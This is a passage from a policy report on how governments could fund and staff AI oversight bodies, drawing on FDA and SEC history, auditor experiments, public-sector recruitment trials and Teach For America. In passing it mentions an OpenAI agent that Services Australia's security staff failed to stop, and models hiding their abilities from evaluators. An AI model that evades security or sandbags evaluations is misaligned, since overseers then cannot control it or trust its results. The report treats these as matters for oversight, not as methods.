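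The most natural alternative explanation is that difficult drugs take longer to review and are more likely to cause problems later. This does not refute Carpenter's result, because his comparison group included drugs approved after the deadline, which presumably were often the most difficult. But very few drugs are withdrawn, so a few corrections can change the estimate a lot. GAO had the same problem when it compared the eight years before and after the fees began. The share of drugs later withdrawn rose only from 3.10% to 3.47%, and the FDA said this was no real increase.

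Officials also hurry decisions when no fee is involved. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) studied the informal deadlines that officials seem to set themselves, such as the end of a month or year. A Cato Institute summary (2021) proposed spreading approvals more evenly, or holding some drugs from busy periods for a second look before final approval.

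There is strong evidence that deadlines changed when drugs were approved, but only suggestive evidence that they made drugs less safe. Congress could fund AI evaluators through fees without promising companies a fast decision. The risk is greater under Gottheimer and Lawler's bill, which would let a developer release its model if the NSA's review ran past the deadline.

### How the SEC left the federal pay scale

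Before 2002 the SEC paid its lawyers, accountants and examiners on the General Schedule, the ordinary fifteen-grade federal pay scale. The agencies that regulate banks had their own, higher scales. SEC officials complained that these agencies paid roughly 25% to 40% more for similar work, and that Wall Street firms paid even more.

GAO told Congress that turnover among the SEC's accountants, lawyers and examiners was almost twice the government average for comparable jobs. GAO's *SEC Operations* (2002) found that staff shortages had delayed essential tasks such as issuing guidance, and that the SEC mostly reacted to problems because it had only enough staff for the duties the law required. The SEC had tried special pay rates and retention bonuses, with limited success.

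The Investor and Capital Markets Fee Relief Act of 2002 exempted the SEC from the General Schedule so it could match pay at the other financial regulators. The SEC replaced the old grades with 17 of its own, according to an SEC review (2016).

The 2002 act that raised the SEC's pay limits also lowered the fees that companies and traders paid on securities. Those fees had been bringing in more than the SEC's budget, and supporters of a cut called the surplus an unfair tax on capital, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Securities Fees and SEC Pay Parity*. As with the FDA, Congress relaxed the rules for a regulator in a law that also gave the industry something it wanted.

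The surplus also shows that fees do not necessarily increase a regulator's budget. Congress still set the SEC's budget, so the agency could not spend all the fees the industry paid. When the act passed, Congress had not yet funded the raises, and GAO expected little relief in the short term. The SEC told Congress that year that it could solve its recruitment problems only with continuing funds for the new salaries.

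Staff departures slowed after the change, but pay was only one possible reason. Technology shares had collapsed, so banks and law firms were hiring fewer people. The frauds at Enron and WorldCom made the SEC's work more prominent, and Congress raised its budget to a record $716 million for 2003. That year Congress also let the SEC hire accountants, economists and examiners without the usual competition. Any of these could have helped the SEC keep or attract staff, and they happened too close together to separate their effects.

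GAO surveyed SEC staff in 2001 and again after the pay reform. In the first survey, staff were overwhelmingly unhappy with their pay. In the second, they were more content with it but still unhappy with management, according to FEDweek's *SEC Employees OK With Pay But Not Management, Says Survey*. The raises therefore seem to have dealt with the complaint they were meant to address. But staff who are satisfied with their pay may still leave, and GAO had warned before the reform that the SEC's culture and personnel practices might also be driving people out.

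This evidence suggests only that higher pay probably helped. A stronger test would compare the SEC's lawyers with similar government lawyers who got no raise in the same years. The SEC's pay gap was also easier to close than the one AI regulators face, because some of its lawyers were leaving for other government agencies, whose salaries the SEC could match. AISI and CAISI mainly compete with companies whose pay no government has tried to match.

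### What a fee on AI developers would have to raise

New York has already decided to charge AI companies for their oversight. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Polk (2026). The act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. "Large frontier developers" must fund the office through pro rata assessments, each paying a share of the cost, according to the encyclopedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.

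The department already charges banks and insurers for their supervision, but it will have very few AI companies to charge. The law's main obligations apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026).

Every three months, those companies must send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. The department can also write rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

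New York's office could be much smaller than AISI, but AISI's budget of £66 million a year (about $85 million) is a useful upper example. Suppose five developers had to pay that sum between them. Three have annual revenue of $20 billion, one has $9 billion and one has $1 billion. They could split the bill equally or in proportion to revenue.

| Developer's yearly revenue | Equal split | As a share of revenue | Fee in proportion to revenue |
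|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion (three companies) | $17 million each | 0.085% | $24.3 million each |
| $9 billion | $17 million | 0.19% | $10.9 million |
| $1 billion | $17 million | 1.7% | $1.2 million |

The proportional fee is about 0.12% of revenue, which any of these companies could afford. An equal split would be a real burden on the smallest company and favour the largest. To cover CAISI's $10 million a year, the proportional fee would be $2.9 million for each of the three big companies and about $143,000 for the smallest.

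The harder problem is that the office would depend on so few payers. If one of the $20 billion companies merged with a rival outside the scheme or successfully challenged the fee in court, the other four would have to pay 40% more, or the office would lose more than a quarter of its income. The FDA's fee income is much safer. In 2025 it collected annual fees on 2,781 drug products, which are meant to supply 80% of its fee income. In fiscal 2024, the fees for new applications, which supply the rest, brought in 25% less than expected, but total collections were almost exactly on target.

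The FDA also keeps a reserve of fee money, which at the end of fiscal 2025 could cover about eleven and a half weeks of work. That would let reviewers continue through a gap in appropriations. An AI office with five payers would need a larger reserve, perhaps a year's costs, because making up for the loss of one payer could take longer than resolving a late budget.

New York's arrangement avoids the FDA's deadline problem because developers do not need the office's approval before releasing a model. But that also means they get nothing obvious for the fee. Drug companies defend PDUFA every five years because their products would otherwise wait in a queue. An AI company has less reason to defend a fee that pays people to read its incident reports, unless it thinks the alternative is a stricter law.

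### Private auditors

Governments could also leave most of the checking to private firms, which do not have to follow public pay scales or nationality rules. California's AB 1405 would have AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would list them publicly and take reports of misconduct. Illinois's SB 315 also relies on outside auditors. Under a federal draft bill by Obernolte and Trahan, CAISI would have licensed auditors of AI models.

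A register lets the public see who the auditors are and makes it possible to strike off a dishonest one. Licensing takes more work because the government has to decide what a competent auditor must know and test whether each applicant knows it. For frontier models, it would need staff who could write that test, and AISI and CAISI want to hire the same scarce people as evaluators.

Auditors have a conflict of interest when the company they inspect chooses and pays them. Esther Duflo and colleagues studied this in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), an experiment with almost 500 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants normally hired their own auditors, who tended to report pollution just below the legal limit even when the true level was higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund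 and sent other engineers to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants then polluted less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show whether assigning the auditors, paying them centrally or repeating their measurements accounted for most of the effect. Its method would transfer fairly well to AI, where a state could collect the fees, choose an auditor for each developer and repeat a sample of the tests. But a model's abilities are much harder to measure than smoke from a chimney, and two honest evaluators may get different results because one was better at drawing those abilities out.

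Checking auditors can itself become a large job. Enron's collapse brought down its auditor, Arthur Andersen, and Congress responded in 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. Fees on listed companies and stockbrokers fund most of the board's work, and its employees are not civil servants, so federal pay scales do not apply to them. Its 2025 budget was almost $400 million, several times AISI's.

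AI has far fewer companies to audit. Suppose ten developers each have one audit a year, and repeating the important tests in an audit takes four specialists three months. Repeating those tests for all ten audits would take ten people working full time, and repeating them for three would take three people. With lawyers, managers and staff to handle complaints, a government might need 15 or 20 people, compared with more than 100 technical staff at AISI.

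That is a real saving, but those few specialists would have to be good enough to find mistakes made by better-paid auditors. The government would still need its own staff for classified tests and enforcement.

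## Field experiments on pay, status and who applies for government jobs

A government that funds AI oversight still has to persuade people to apply for the jobs. Many officials worry that offering higher pay and better careers will attract people who care less about the public. Researchers have tested this for jobs unrelated to AI in Mexico, Uganda, Zambia and the American city of Chattanooga, by changing what a recruiter offered or advertised and comparing the people who responded.

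### Why government work has low standing

An official who prevents a disaster usually has no visible result to show. If the security staff of Services Australia had stopped OpenAI's agent in June 2026, few people would have heard of them. They missed it, and emails about their response ended up in parliament. When companies make mistakes, they seldom have to publish their staff's messages from the time.

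Politicians can also win votes by attacking officials, who must stay neutral and so cannot easily reply. Ronald Reagan called government "the problem" in his 1981 inaugural address. Russell Vought, who became Trump's budget director for the second time in 2025, said in a 2023 speech that he wanted bureaucrats to be "traumatically affected" and not to want to go to work.

Low pay adds to the problem because people read a salary as a sign of what a job is worth. A candidate who sees a company offering three times as much may conclude that the government doesn't value the work, or that its staff couldn't get better jobs.

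Survey results are more mixed. The Pew Research Center found in 2022 that 52% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in career government employees, compared with 39% for officials appointed by the president. Charities may be government's main rival for idealistic students. Paul Light, a scholar of public administration, surveyed American college seniors in 2003 and found that they rated nonprofit organisations well above government at helping people.

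Technologists have more specific complaints. *A Future of Failure?* (2013), a Freedman Consulting report based largely on interviews, listed low pay, little chance to do pioneering work and a culture that resisted innovators. AI specialists may be easier to attract than this suggests. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported in 2020 that most of the American AI professionals it surveyed were positive or neutral about working on projects funded by the Defense Department, often because the research was interesting or could do good. But joining a funded project is a much smaller commitment than leaving a company for a government salary. Some have also left government over what it asked them to do. In February 2025, 21 people resigned from what had been the US Digital Service, a White House technology unit, saying they would not use their skills to compromise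 government systems.

Between 7% and 9% of US federal employees are under 30, depending on the year and who is counted, compared with about a fifth of all American workers. Low esteem may be one reason, but many federal jobs also require experience, the hiring rules favour veterans, and staff with good pensions tend to stay. The mass dismissals of early 2025 also fell heavily on people in their first year or two of a job.

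### Two views of what higher pay does

Public service motivation is the wish to serve the public as a reason for choosing a job. James Perry and Lois Wise, two American scholars of public administration, developed the idea in 1990, and in 1996 Perry published a questionnaire to measure it. Respondents rate their agreement with 40 statements on topics such as civic duty, compassion, self-sacrifice and the appeal of making policy. Reviews of later research found that people with higher scores tended to perform better in public jobs. A weakness of the questionnaire is that job applicants can guess which answers look good.

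*Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2013) uses a simple model to show why higher pay could either lower or raise the motivation of applicants. In the model, a person wants a public job if its pay plus the value they place on serving the public is more than they could earn elsewhere. Suppose the job pays 50, and Ana and Ben could each earn 60 elsewhere. Ana values public service at 20, so she applies, but Ben places no value on it, so he does not.

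If the government raises the pay to 65, Ben applies too, and the applicants' average motivation falls. But the raise may also attract Carla, who could earn 90 elsewhere and values public service at 30. She would have refused the job at 50, and she is more capable and more motivated than Ana. Whether a raise does harm depends on how many people are like Ben and how many are like Carla, which only an experiment can show.

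### Higher pay in Mexico and Uganda

In 2011 Mexico's federal government set out to hire 350 community development agents for some of the country's poorest and most violent municipalities. The agents would find out which public services people lacked and report back. Recruiters advertised at colleges in 106 towns and told people who registered what the job paid. The salary was set at random for each town, at 5,000 pesos a month (then about $500) in 65 towns and 3,750 pesos in the other 41. In all, 2,254 people took a three-hour exam that covered reasoning, personality and public service motivation.

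The higher wage attracted more able applicants. In their last jobs they had earned about 820 pesos a month more than the 3,480-peso average among applicants in towns offering the lower wage. They scored half a point higher on a 12-question reasoning test, were more conscientious and had slightly higher public service motivation. They were about as likely to have volunteered in the past year but almost ten percentage points less likely to have done charity work. Overall, paying a third more does not appear to have harmed motivation.

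Higher pay also made candidates more likely to take the job once they were chosen. The government chose at random from those who had done well enough on the reasoning test, and about 43% of those chosen took the job at the lower wage, compared with 58% at the higher one. Few people refused outright at either wage. Most of the difference came from candidates whom recruiters could not reach three or four weeks after the exam, some of whom had probably found other work or lost interest. The higher wage made remote posts easier to fill too. When the job was more than 200 kilometres from home, about a quarter of the candidates whom recruiters reached accepted at the lower wage, compared with about 80% at the higher one.

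Dal Bó and colleagues estimated that a 1% rise in pay increased the number of people the government could recruit by about 2%. That estimate depends partly on a 26% rise in applicants per town, which could have been due to chance. They did not follow the recruits into their jobs, so the experiment cannot show whether the better-paid ones did better work.

An experiment in Uganda found that advertising higher pay put motivated people off. BRAC, a development charity founded in Bangladesh, was recruiting women as community health promoters, a job that combined health advice with commercial work. Deserranno (*Financial Incentives as Signals*, 2019) varied the earnings that women heard about before they decided whether to apply. The sample of 11,708 women included 4,863 potential applicants and 6,845 who took part in a separate test of how the pay figure changed their view of the job, according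 to J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*.

Advertising higher earnings attracted 36% more applicants and made vacancies easier to fill, according to a summary of *Financial Incentives as Signals* by a research institute at BRAC University. But women assumed that a better-paid promoter did less good for the community, and those who most wanted to help others became less likely to apply. Deserranno found that women with this motivation stayed longer and performed better.

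Both results could be right if applicants use the pay to judge what kind of job it is. The promoter's job was partly charitable and partly commercial, so high pay may have made it look more like sales work. The Mexican job was plainly government work for poor communities, and a good salary would not have changed how applicants saw it. This explanation is a guess, because the two experiments also differed in country, employer and how they measured motivation.

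### Careers and service in Zambia and Chattanooga

A recruiter can also appeal to ambition without mentioning pay. In 2010 Zambia's health ministry created a civil service job, community health assistant, to replace informal workers who were often volunteers for churches and charities. A ministry official asked whether offering a career would bring in "people with less sense of community", as one of the researchers recalled in the American Economic Association's *Does offering more career advancement attract less motivated workers?*

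In *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (2020), Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues randomly assigned one of two recruitment posters to each of 48 districts. The career poster listed jobs that recruits might later reach, such as nurse and clinical officer, and promised contact with medical experts. The community poster promised skills for keeping family and neighbours healthy, and the chance to become "a respected leader in your community". Both posters therefore offered status, one in the medical profession and the other in the village.

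The ministry received 2,457 applications, and 1,585 eligible people came to an interview. Those who had seen the career poster had better exam results and were more likely to want a higher-ranking job. They seemed slightly less attached to their community on average, though that difference could have been due to chance. The difference did not appear among the applicants with the best exam results, and the hiring panels gave exam results the most weight. As a result, the people hired in the career districts had better exam results than those hired elsewhere and were just as attached to their communities.

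Ashraf and colleagues explain this with the reasoning that applies to Carla. An able person has good alternatives, so she is unlikely to apply for a modest public job unless she cares about the work. A career offer also attracts some less able people who care less about the work, but they do no harm if the panel turns them down.

All the recruits then trained together for a year and learned that they had the same promotion prospects, so any later difference in their work should have come from the kind of people they were. Over the next 18 months, recruits from the career districts each made 94 more household visits (29%) than the others while working similar hours. The number of women giving birth in health centres also rose by an extra 30% in their districts.

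The experiment's most striking result, a 25% lower share of underweight children in the career districts, is less certain than its results on visits and births. It is based on measurements of 582 children, and when the researchers used stricter methods, it missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, narrowly or clearly depending on the method.

Few of the recruits got the careers they were promised. By 2019, only five of the 307 original health assistants had applied for the training that leads to a higher post, and three had got a place. In 2021 the academic James Wintrup used the trial to argue that such experiments can do harm. Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues replied that he had misunderstood it. There is some evidence that recruits are more likely to leave when a job disappoints them. In Uganda, health promoters who earned less than they had expected were 14 percentage points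 more likely to leave within two years.

American police forces usually recruit with appeals to service, and serving officers report a similar motive. When asked why they had joined, 1,194 officers gave their highest scores to helping people in the community, according to the Behavioral Insights Team's *Behavioral Insights for Building the Police Force of Tomorrow* (2019). But these officers had already chosen the job, and the same appeal might do little to persuade somebody who had never considered it.

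*Nudging Diversity* (Linos, 2021) divides recruitment into five stages: candidates apply, pass the assessment, accept the job, perform well and stay. In an experiment published in 2018, Linos tried to influence the first stage by sending postcards to people in Chattanooga, Tennessee. Each postcard stressed service, the impact of police work, its challenge or its career benefits, and a comparison group received no postcard.

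Only 0.21% of people who received no postcard applied, compared with 0.32% of those whose postcard asked whether they were ready to serve. The Behavioral Insights Team treated this as no real improvement. Postcards about challenge or career benefits tripled the application rate, and more than quadrupled it among people of colour, with no observable loss of applicant quality. But even the tripled rate was well below 1%, so Linos had few applicants to compare and could easily have missed a moderate fall in quality. People drawn to service may also have applied without a postcard, so her results do not show that service is unimportant to police officers.

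Changing the offer does not always change who takes a job. *Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality* reported that, in an experiment on disease surveillance, financial incentives and community monitoring mattered but had little effect through recruitment. The experiments together give governments little reason to keep pay low to protect motivation. The clear counterexample is the Uganda experiment, which concerned a job whose purpose was easy to doubt.

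### How much of this applies to AI specialists

Both wages the Mexican government offered were competitive. The lower was more than about 65% of workers in the region earned, and the higher was more than about 80% earned. But AI companies pay experienced researchers so much that AISI could raise its salaries by a third and still be far behind. We can therefore learn little about AI recruitment from the Mexican estimate of how many more people each extra peso brings in.

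A researcher who could earn £400,000 at a company would accept AISI's top package of £145,000 only if she valued something else about the job at £255,000 a year or more. Nobody with that alternative would come for the money alone, so a government can raise pay a long way before it attracts experts who don't care about the work. The risk of attracting such people is greater in junior and policy jobs, where companies may offer only a little more than the government.

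Even so, people may accept low pay for reasons other than public spirit. Someone who has made a fortune in AI can afford to take a government salary, and another may see two years in government as preparation for a better job in industry. In Zambia, the career ladder led to nursing and other jobs in the same health service, but an AI evaluator's next step up may be a job at one of the companies whose models she tests. Advertising her post as a career boost could therefore add to the conflicts of interest that testing bodies already face.

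For people who own company shares, moving to government is a larger sacrifice than the difference in salary. An evaluator may have to sell a large stake in an AI developer before she can test its models. The US government can let her postpone the tax on the sale if she reinvests in approved assets, but that doesn't help her find a buyer if the company is private.

She may also lose shares that her employer has promised but not yet handed over. If those shares were worth $1 million over two years, no likely raise would make up for them. A one-third raise on the $169,279 salary that CAISI planned to pay its more senior technical recruits would give her about $113,000 more over the same period.

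Access to computing power and unreleased models may therefore attract more researchers than a raise would. None of the four experiments tested a similar offer. The closest was Linos's use of postcards about the challenge of police work. The job also has to match the advert. A researcher who joins a testing body to study new models and publish the results will be disappointed if companies withhold the models or, as happened at CAISI in 2026, the administration stops the reports.

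Recruiters could apply the findings on delays and screening without knowing how AI specialists respond to pay. In Mexico, recruiters could no longer reach many candidates within a month of the exam, and the EU AI Office has lost candidates to similar delays. In Zambia, attracting ambitious people was less risky because exam results helped the panels choose the most able applicants. AISI's technical interviews probably serve the same purpose.

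A testing body could also run its own experiment by randomly varying whether adverts for the same post lead with pay, model access or public service, and recording who applied, passed the technical interview and accepted the job. With only a few dozen hires a year, it would need a long time to learn which advert brought in the best evaluators, but it could compare the applicants after one or two rounds. Researchers have already run recruitment experiments within Teach For America, an American programme that places graduates in schools.

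## How Teach For America used selectivity to recruit

Teach For America (TFA) is a nonprofit that persuades graduates with good alternatives to spend two years teaching in schools that struggle to find staff. Its teachers earn the ordinary salary of the school district that employs them, and TFA mainly adds the honour of being selected. Researchers have studied it more closely than any other prestige programme, with three large trials of its teachers and several experiments on its recruitment.

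Wendy Kopp proposed Teach For America (TFA) in her undergraduate thesis at Princeton University in 1989. Banks and consulting firms were competing for her classmates, and she thought many would teach if somebody recruited them as hard. The first teachers started in 1990. TFA sought and recruited people who would not otherwise have considered teaching. For *The Effects of Teach For America on Students* (2004), Decker, Mayer and Glazerman surveyed TFA teachers in six regions. Only 3% had a degree in education when they began teaching. About 70% had attended colleges that a leading guide ranked as very competitive or better, compared with fewer than 4% of the other teachers in the same schools.

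### Being chosen as a reward

Employers cannot directly see how able a graduate is. The economist Michael Spence argued in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) that a credential can therefore be valuable even if earning it teaches nothing, as long as weaker candidates find it harder to get.

Suppose a fifth of applicants to a selective programme are excellent, and its interviews lead it to accept 40% of the excellent ones and 10% of the rest. It accepts 16% of all applicants, and half of those are excellent. An employer who knows only that a candidate got in should put her chance of being excellent at 50% instead of 20%.

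The honour is valuable because the interviews help identify excellent applicants. If the programme chose the same 16% by lottery, only 20% of its recruits would be excellent, instead of 50%. But outsiders see the acceptance rate and not the interviews, so a programme can look more selective just by attracting more hopeless applications. It also risks its reputation when it grows. If it doubled its intake by taking 60% of the excellent applicants and 25% of the rest, the excellent share of its recruits would fall to 37.5%.

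TFA's selection process had three stages in 2012: an online application with a writing exercise, a telephone interview, and a day of interviews, group discussions and a sample lesson. *Impacts of the Teach For America Investing in Innovation Scale-Up* (Clark, Isenberg and colleagues, 2015) reported that about 17% of applicants that year got an offer and 71% of those accepted it. Colleges helped to advertise the honour of being selected. Holy Cross, a small college in Massachusetts, announced in *Holy Cross Magazine* that 17 of its graduates had joined TFA, which it said had an acceptance rate of 11%. That lower figure is probably the share of applicants who joined.

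Teach For America recruited at elite universities, which made teaching respectable among students who watch what their ablest classmates do. At 135 colleges, more than 5% of graduating students applied in 2012. The two-year commitment made teaching less risky for students who planned another career, and some employers and graduate schools let recruits defer their offers until they had finished.

Recruits also join as a group. They train together for five weeks in the summer, and TFA usually places several of them in the same school. In *Teach For America's Tutoring Focus Is Now Helping Drive Teacher Recruitment* (Sparks, 2026), TFA's chief executive, Aneesh Sohoni, says that other recruits kept him going when his own teaching went badly. After leaving the programme, recruits belong to a network of almost 70,000 former members, some of whom run schools or school systems and can hire them.

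### Growth and decline

| Year | Applicants | New teachers |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 4,068 | 868 |
| 2003 | 15,706 | 1,656 |
| 2013 | 57,226 | about 6,000 |
| 2015 | 44,181 | about 4,100 |
| 2017 | 49,000 | 3,559 |
| 2022 | – | about 1,600 |
| 2025 | – | more than 2,300 |

In *Teach For America's New CEO* (Hess, 2026), Sohoni said that the number of new teachers had risen by 43% in three years. The figure is correct, but the rise is from the low point in 2022, and the 2025 intake was still about 60% below the peak.

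TFA has also become less selective, though by how much is hard to tell. Time (2015) gave an acceptance rate of 15%. For recent years, EBSCO, a research database, gives about 18%, and other sources give about 25%. If roughly 70% of people with an offer still accept it, these rates and the 2025 intake imply between 13,000 and 18,000 applicants, at most a third of the 2013 total.

Part of TFA's earlier success may have been luck. It peaked after the 2008 recession, when graduates were short of work and a guaranteed job was attractive, Melissa Arnold Lyon, a public policy researcher, told Education Week (2025). Some of the decline was TFA's own choice, because it cut back its recruiting after hundreds of qualified applicants ended up on waiting lists, according to K-12 Dive, an education news site. But prestige also failed to protect TFA from a strong job market and teaching's falling reputation.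 Enrolment in all American teacher training fell by 18% in the eight years to 2018, according to Chalkbeat's *As pandemic complicates recruitment* (2022). By 2022 TFA was offering every new teacher at least $5,000 towards certification and moving costs.

TFA now relies on a less demanding first step, its Ignite programme, which pays college students to tutor for five hours a week. Ignite had 5,500 tutors in 2026, more than TFA's 4,170 first- and second-year teachers, and over 500 tutors had gone on to teach. The mix of universities that recruits come from has also changed. Arizona State, a very large public university, sent the second-highest number of recruits in 2025, ahead of the University of California, Berkeley, according to ASU News' *ASU again among top contributors to Teach for America* (2025).

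### One sentence in an offer letter

If prestige depends partly on what other people choose, telling candidates about those choices should affect their own. *Can Social Information Affect What Job You Choose and Keep?* (Coffman, Featherstone and Kessler, 2017) tested this on 6,685 people admitted to TFA for autumn 2012. Half received the usual offer letter, and the rest received the same letter with a final sentence saying that more than 84% of those admitted the year before had decided to join.

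Of the group that received the usual letter, 77.3% accepted, and the extra sentence raised that rate by about two percentage points. A year later, 58% of the first group returned for a second year of teaching, compared with about 61% of the group whose letter included the sentence. So the people the sentence persuaded did not drop out faster than anyone else.

An effect of two points is small, but most of these people were going to accept anyway. Coffman and colleagues calculated that the sentence persuaded about 8% of those who would otherwise have said no. The effect was larger, at three to five points, among people who seemed undecided, such as those who had not got their preferred subject and region. It had no measurable effect on people who were already certain. The overall effect on acceptance was only borderline significant until the researchers adjusted for applicants' backgrounds.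 The evidence for an effect on returning for a second year was stronger.

A survey suggested why the sentence worked. People who got the usual letter guessed on average that 68% of admitted applicants would join, so learning that the figure was 84% would have made the job look more popular than they expected. The experiment did not vary the acceptance rate that candidates saw, and nobody has shown as clearly that a low acceptance rate attracts applicants.

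Money mattered to a different group, the applicants who could least afford to start teaching. Career benefits that come years later are of little use to someone who cannot cover the first month's rent. In *Liquidity Affects Job Choice*, Coffman, Conlon and colleagues (2019) randomly increased the financial support for nearly 7,300 prospective teachers who had asked for help with the move into teaching. Another $600 in grants or loans made no difference to most of them, but it led more of those in the worst financial position to join.

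### What pupils learned

Attracting impressive graduates is useful only if they teach well. Mathematica, an American research company, ran three trials that randomly assigned pupils in the same school and grade to a TFA teacher or to another teacher. This made the two groups alike at the start of the year, so the researchers could attribute later differences in test scores to the teachers.

| Trial | Pupils | Effect in maths | Effect in reading |
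|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Grades 1–5 | +0.15 | None found |
| 2013 | Middle and high school | +0.07 | Not studied |
| 2015 | Preschool to grade 5 | None found | None overall, +0.12 up to grade 2 |

The effects are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely pupils' scores are spread. An effect of 0.15 would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 56th, and an effect of 0.07 to about the 53rd. Decker and colleagues estimated that the 2004 result was equivalent to roughly one extra month of maths teaching. When they compared only teachers in their first three years, the effect rose to 0.26.

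The 2013 trial had the most impressive result. TFA's maths teachers did better than both novice and experienced colleagues, according to *The Effectiveness of Secondary Math Teachers from Teach For America*, a summary by the federal service agency AmeriCorps. The 2015 trial is weaker evidence because it could easily have missed a small effect. It included only 66 TFA teachers, according to the Shanker Institute's *The Smoke And The Fire From Evaluations Of Teach For America*.

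The 2015 trial also followed a rapid expansion. The federal government had given TFA $50 million to grow by more than 80%. Clark and Makowsky (2015) found in *Implementation of the Teach For America Investing in Innovation Scale-Up* that the corps grew by 25% in two years and that TFA missed its targets for both size and teacher effectiveness. The lower results could mean that growth diluted selection, but they may have had nothing to do with the expansion, because the trial tested younger pupils than the 2013 trial and used different comparison teachers from the 2004 trial.

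These trials show that selected graduates with five weeks' training can teach as well as their colleagues, or slightly better in maths. They do not show that selectivity was the reason, because they tested selection and training together. The standard of comparison was also modest, since more than half of the novice teachers outside TFA in the 2004 trial had done no practice teaching before they started.

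### Leaving the classroom

Morgaen Donaldson and Susan Moore Johnson, in *TFA Teachers: How Long Do They Teach? Why Do They Leave?* (2011), surveyed people who had joined TFA between 2000 and 2002. About 61% taught for longer than the two years they had promised, and 44% stayed in their first school for more than two years. By the fifth year, about 28% were still teaching, and 15% were still in their first school. Sparks gives a similar recent figure of about a quarter teaching for at least five years.

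Teachers' unions and many education professors argue that Teach For America's (TFA's) model weakens teaching as a profession. They say that if two years and a summer course are enough, governments have less reason to pay for proper training or to treat teaching as a career. In 2009 the head of the country's largest teachers' union complained that some districts were laying off teachers while hiring TFA recruits under contract. TFA answered that it was only one source of staff and that its recruits had to interview for jobs like everybody else.

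Turnover also makes work for the teachers who stay. A school with ten posts has to hire five teachers a year if each stays for two years, but only two a year if each stays for five. *How Teacher Turnover Harms Student Achievement* (2013), by Matthew Ronfeldt, Susanna Loeb and James Wyckoff, found that pupils in New York did worse when more of the teachers in their grade left, including some pupils whose own teachers had stayed. Mathematica's trials would have missed most of this harm because they compared classrooms within the same school, where frequent departures may hold back both groups. But these schools had trouble keeping staff before TFA arrived, and in some of them the alternative to a TFA teacher was a substitute.

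TFA replies that it was never only a way to fill classrooms, and Kopp has described it as an organisation that develops leaders. Former members founded KIPP, one of the largest American networks of charter schools, and others have run the school systems of Louisiana, Tennessee and Washington, D.C. Sohoni told Hess that former members at every level, from teachers to deputy mayors, had been part of Washington's long improvement in maths and reading. They were present, but that doesn't show they caused the improvement, because Washington changed much else in those years, including how it paid and dismissed teachers. Ambitious people might also have reached these posts without TFA.

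Comparing applicants just above and just below the admission cut-off gives a better test. The two groups are almost the same, so if they later differ, the programme is the likely cause. Will Dobbie and Roland Fryer used this method in *The Impact of Voluntary Youth Service on Future Outcomes* (2015) and found that serving in TFA made people more likely to work in education later, more racially tolerant and more optimistic about poor children's prospects. Cecilia Mo and Katharine Conn, in *When Do the Advantaged See the Disadvantages of Others?* (2018), found that well-off participants moved towards the beliefs of disadvantaged Americans, for example by blaming poverty more on an unfair system and less on the poor.

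Both studies relied on surveys that many former applicants did not answer, and their results apply best to people who were narrowly accepted or rejected. The studies are still good evidence that two years in a job can change what someone does and believes afterwards. Whether that makes up for the turnover depends on what former members achieve, which nobody has measured as carefully as the pupils' test scores.

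### Teach First in Britain

Brett Wigdortz, a management consultant, founded Teach First in 2002 and copied most of TFA's design: selective admission, recruitment at leading universities, a short summer course and two years in a school with many poor pupils. The first recruits started in London in 2003. By the mid-2010s Teach First was among the largest graduate recruiters in Britain, so being chosen appealed to British students too. In 2007 Kopp and Wigdortz set up Teach For All, which now links more than 60 such organisations worldwide.

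The results were also similar. *The Impact of Teach First on Pupil Attainment at Age 16* (2017), by Rebecca Allen and Jay Allnutt, compared schools that took Teach First recruits with similar schools that did not yet have any. Exam results rose by about 0.05 standard deviations more in the participating schools. The study was not a randomised trial, and a head teacher who seeks out Teach First may also be improving the school in other ways. Retention was also poor. A 2016 study for the Institute for Fiscal Studies, a British research institute, found that about 40% of Teach First trainees were still in state schools after five years, a lower share than on the other main training routes.

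Josh MacAlister, a former Teach First teacher, applied the method to another undervalued public job by founding Frontline, which recruits graduates into children's social work. He later led a government review of children's social care and was elected to Parliament in 2024. Supporters of short service have careers like his in mind when they defend it, though one example is little evidence of what the typical recruit goes on to do.

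### Fewer posts and scarcer skills

A government that copied TFA to recruit for AI oversight would have far fewer jobs to offer. TFA made 8,245 offers for 2012. NIST asked for 34 new posts at CAISI, and filling them at TFA's rates of selection and acceptance would take about 280 applicants and 48 offers. The Rhodes Scholarships, which send students to Oxford, are famous even though they choose only about 100 people a year, but they have had more than a century to build their reputation. A new scheme with a few dozen members would have no large alumni network to advertise it. Small changes to recruitment would also add fewer people. With 48 offers, a sentence as effective as the one in TFA's letter would bring in about one more person.

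Evaluating AI models also requires scarcer skills than TFA looked for. TFA could consider almost any good graduate because it was willing to teach the job in five weeks. Five weeks would not teach a history graduate to tell whether a model is hiding its abilities. A prestige programme for evaluators would have to either recruit from the few people who already have the skills or train promising beginners for much longer. Training beginners would eventually produce more experts, but it would take up the time of the experienced staff who do the testing.

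Two years is also short for work that takes a long time to learn. A recruit who waited six months for security clearance and spent another six learning the tests and the law would have only one fully productive year before she left. Starting the vetting as soon as she accepts would recover some of that time, if she were willing to delay her start date. TFA's recruits needed background checks to work with children, but not security clearance.

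A large school district can absorb turnover that could cripple a small testing body. If all 38 people in the EU AI Office's safety unit left after two years, the unit would have to hire 19 people a year to stay the same size.

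## The US Tech Force and the federal fellowships before it

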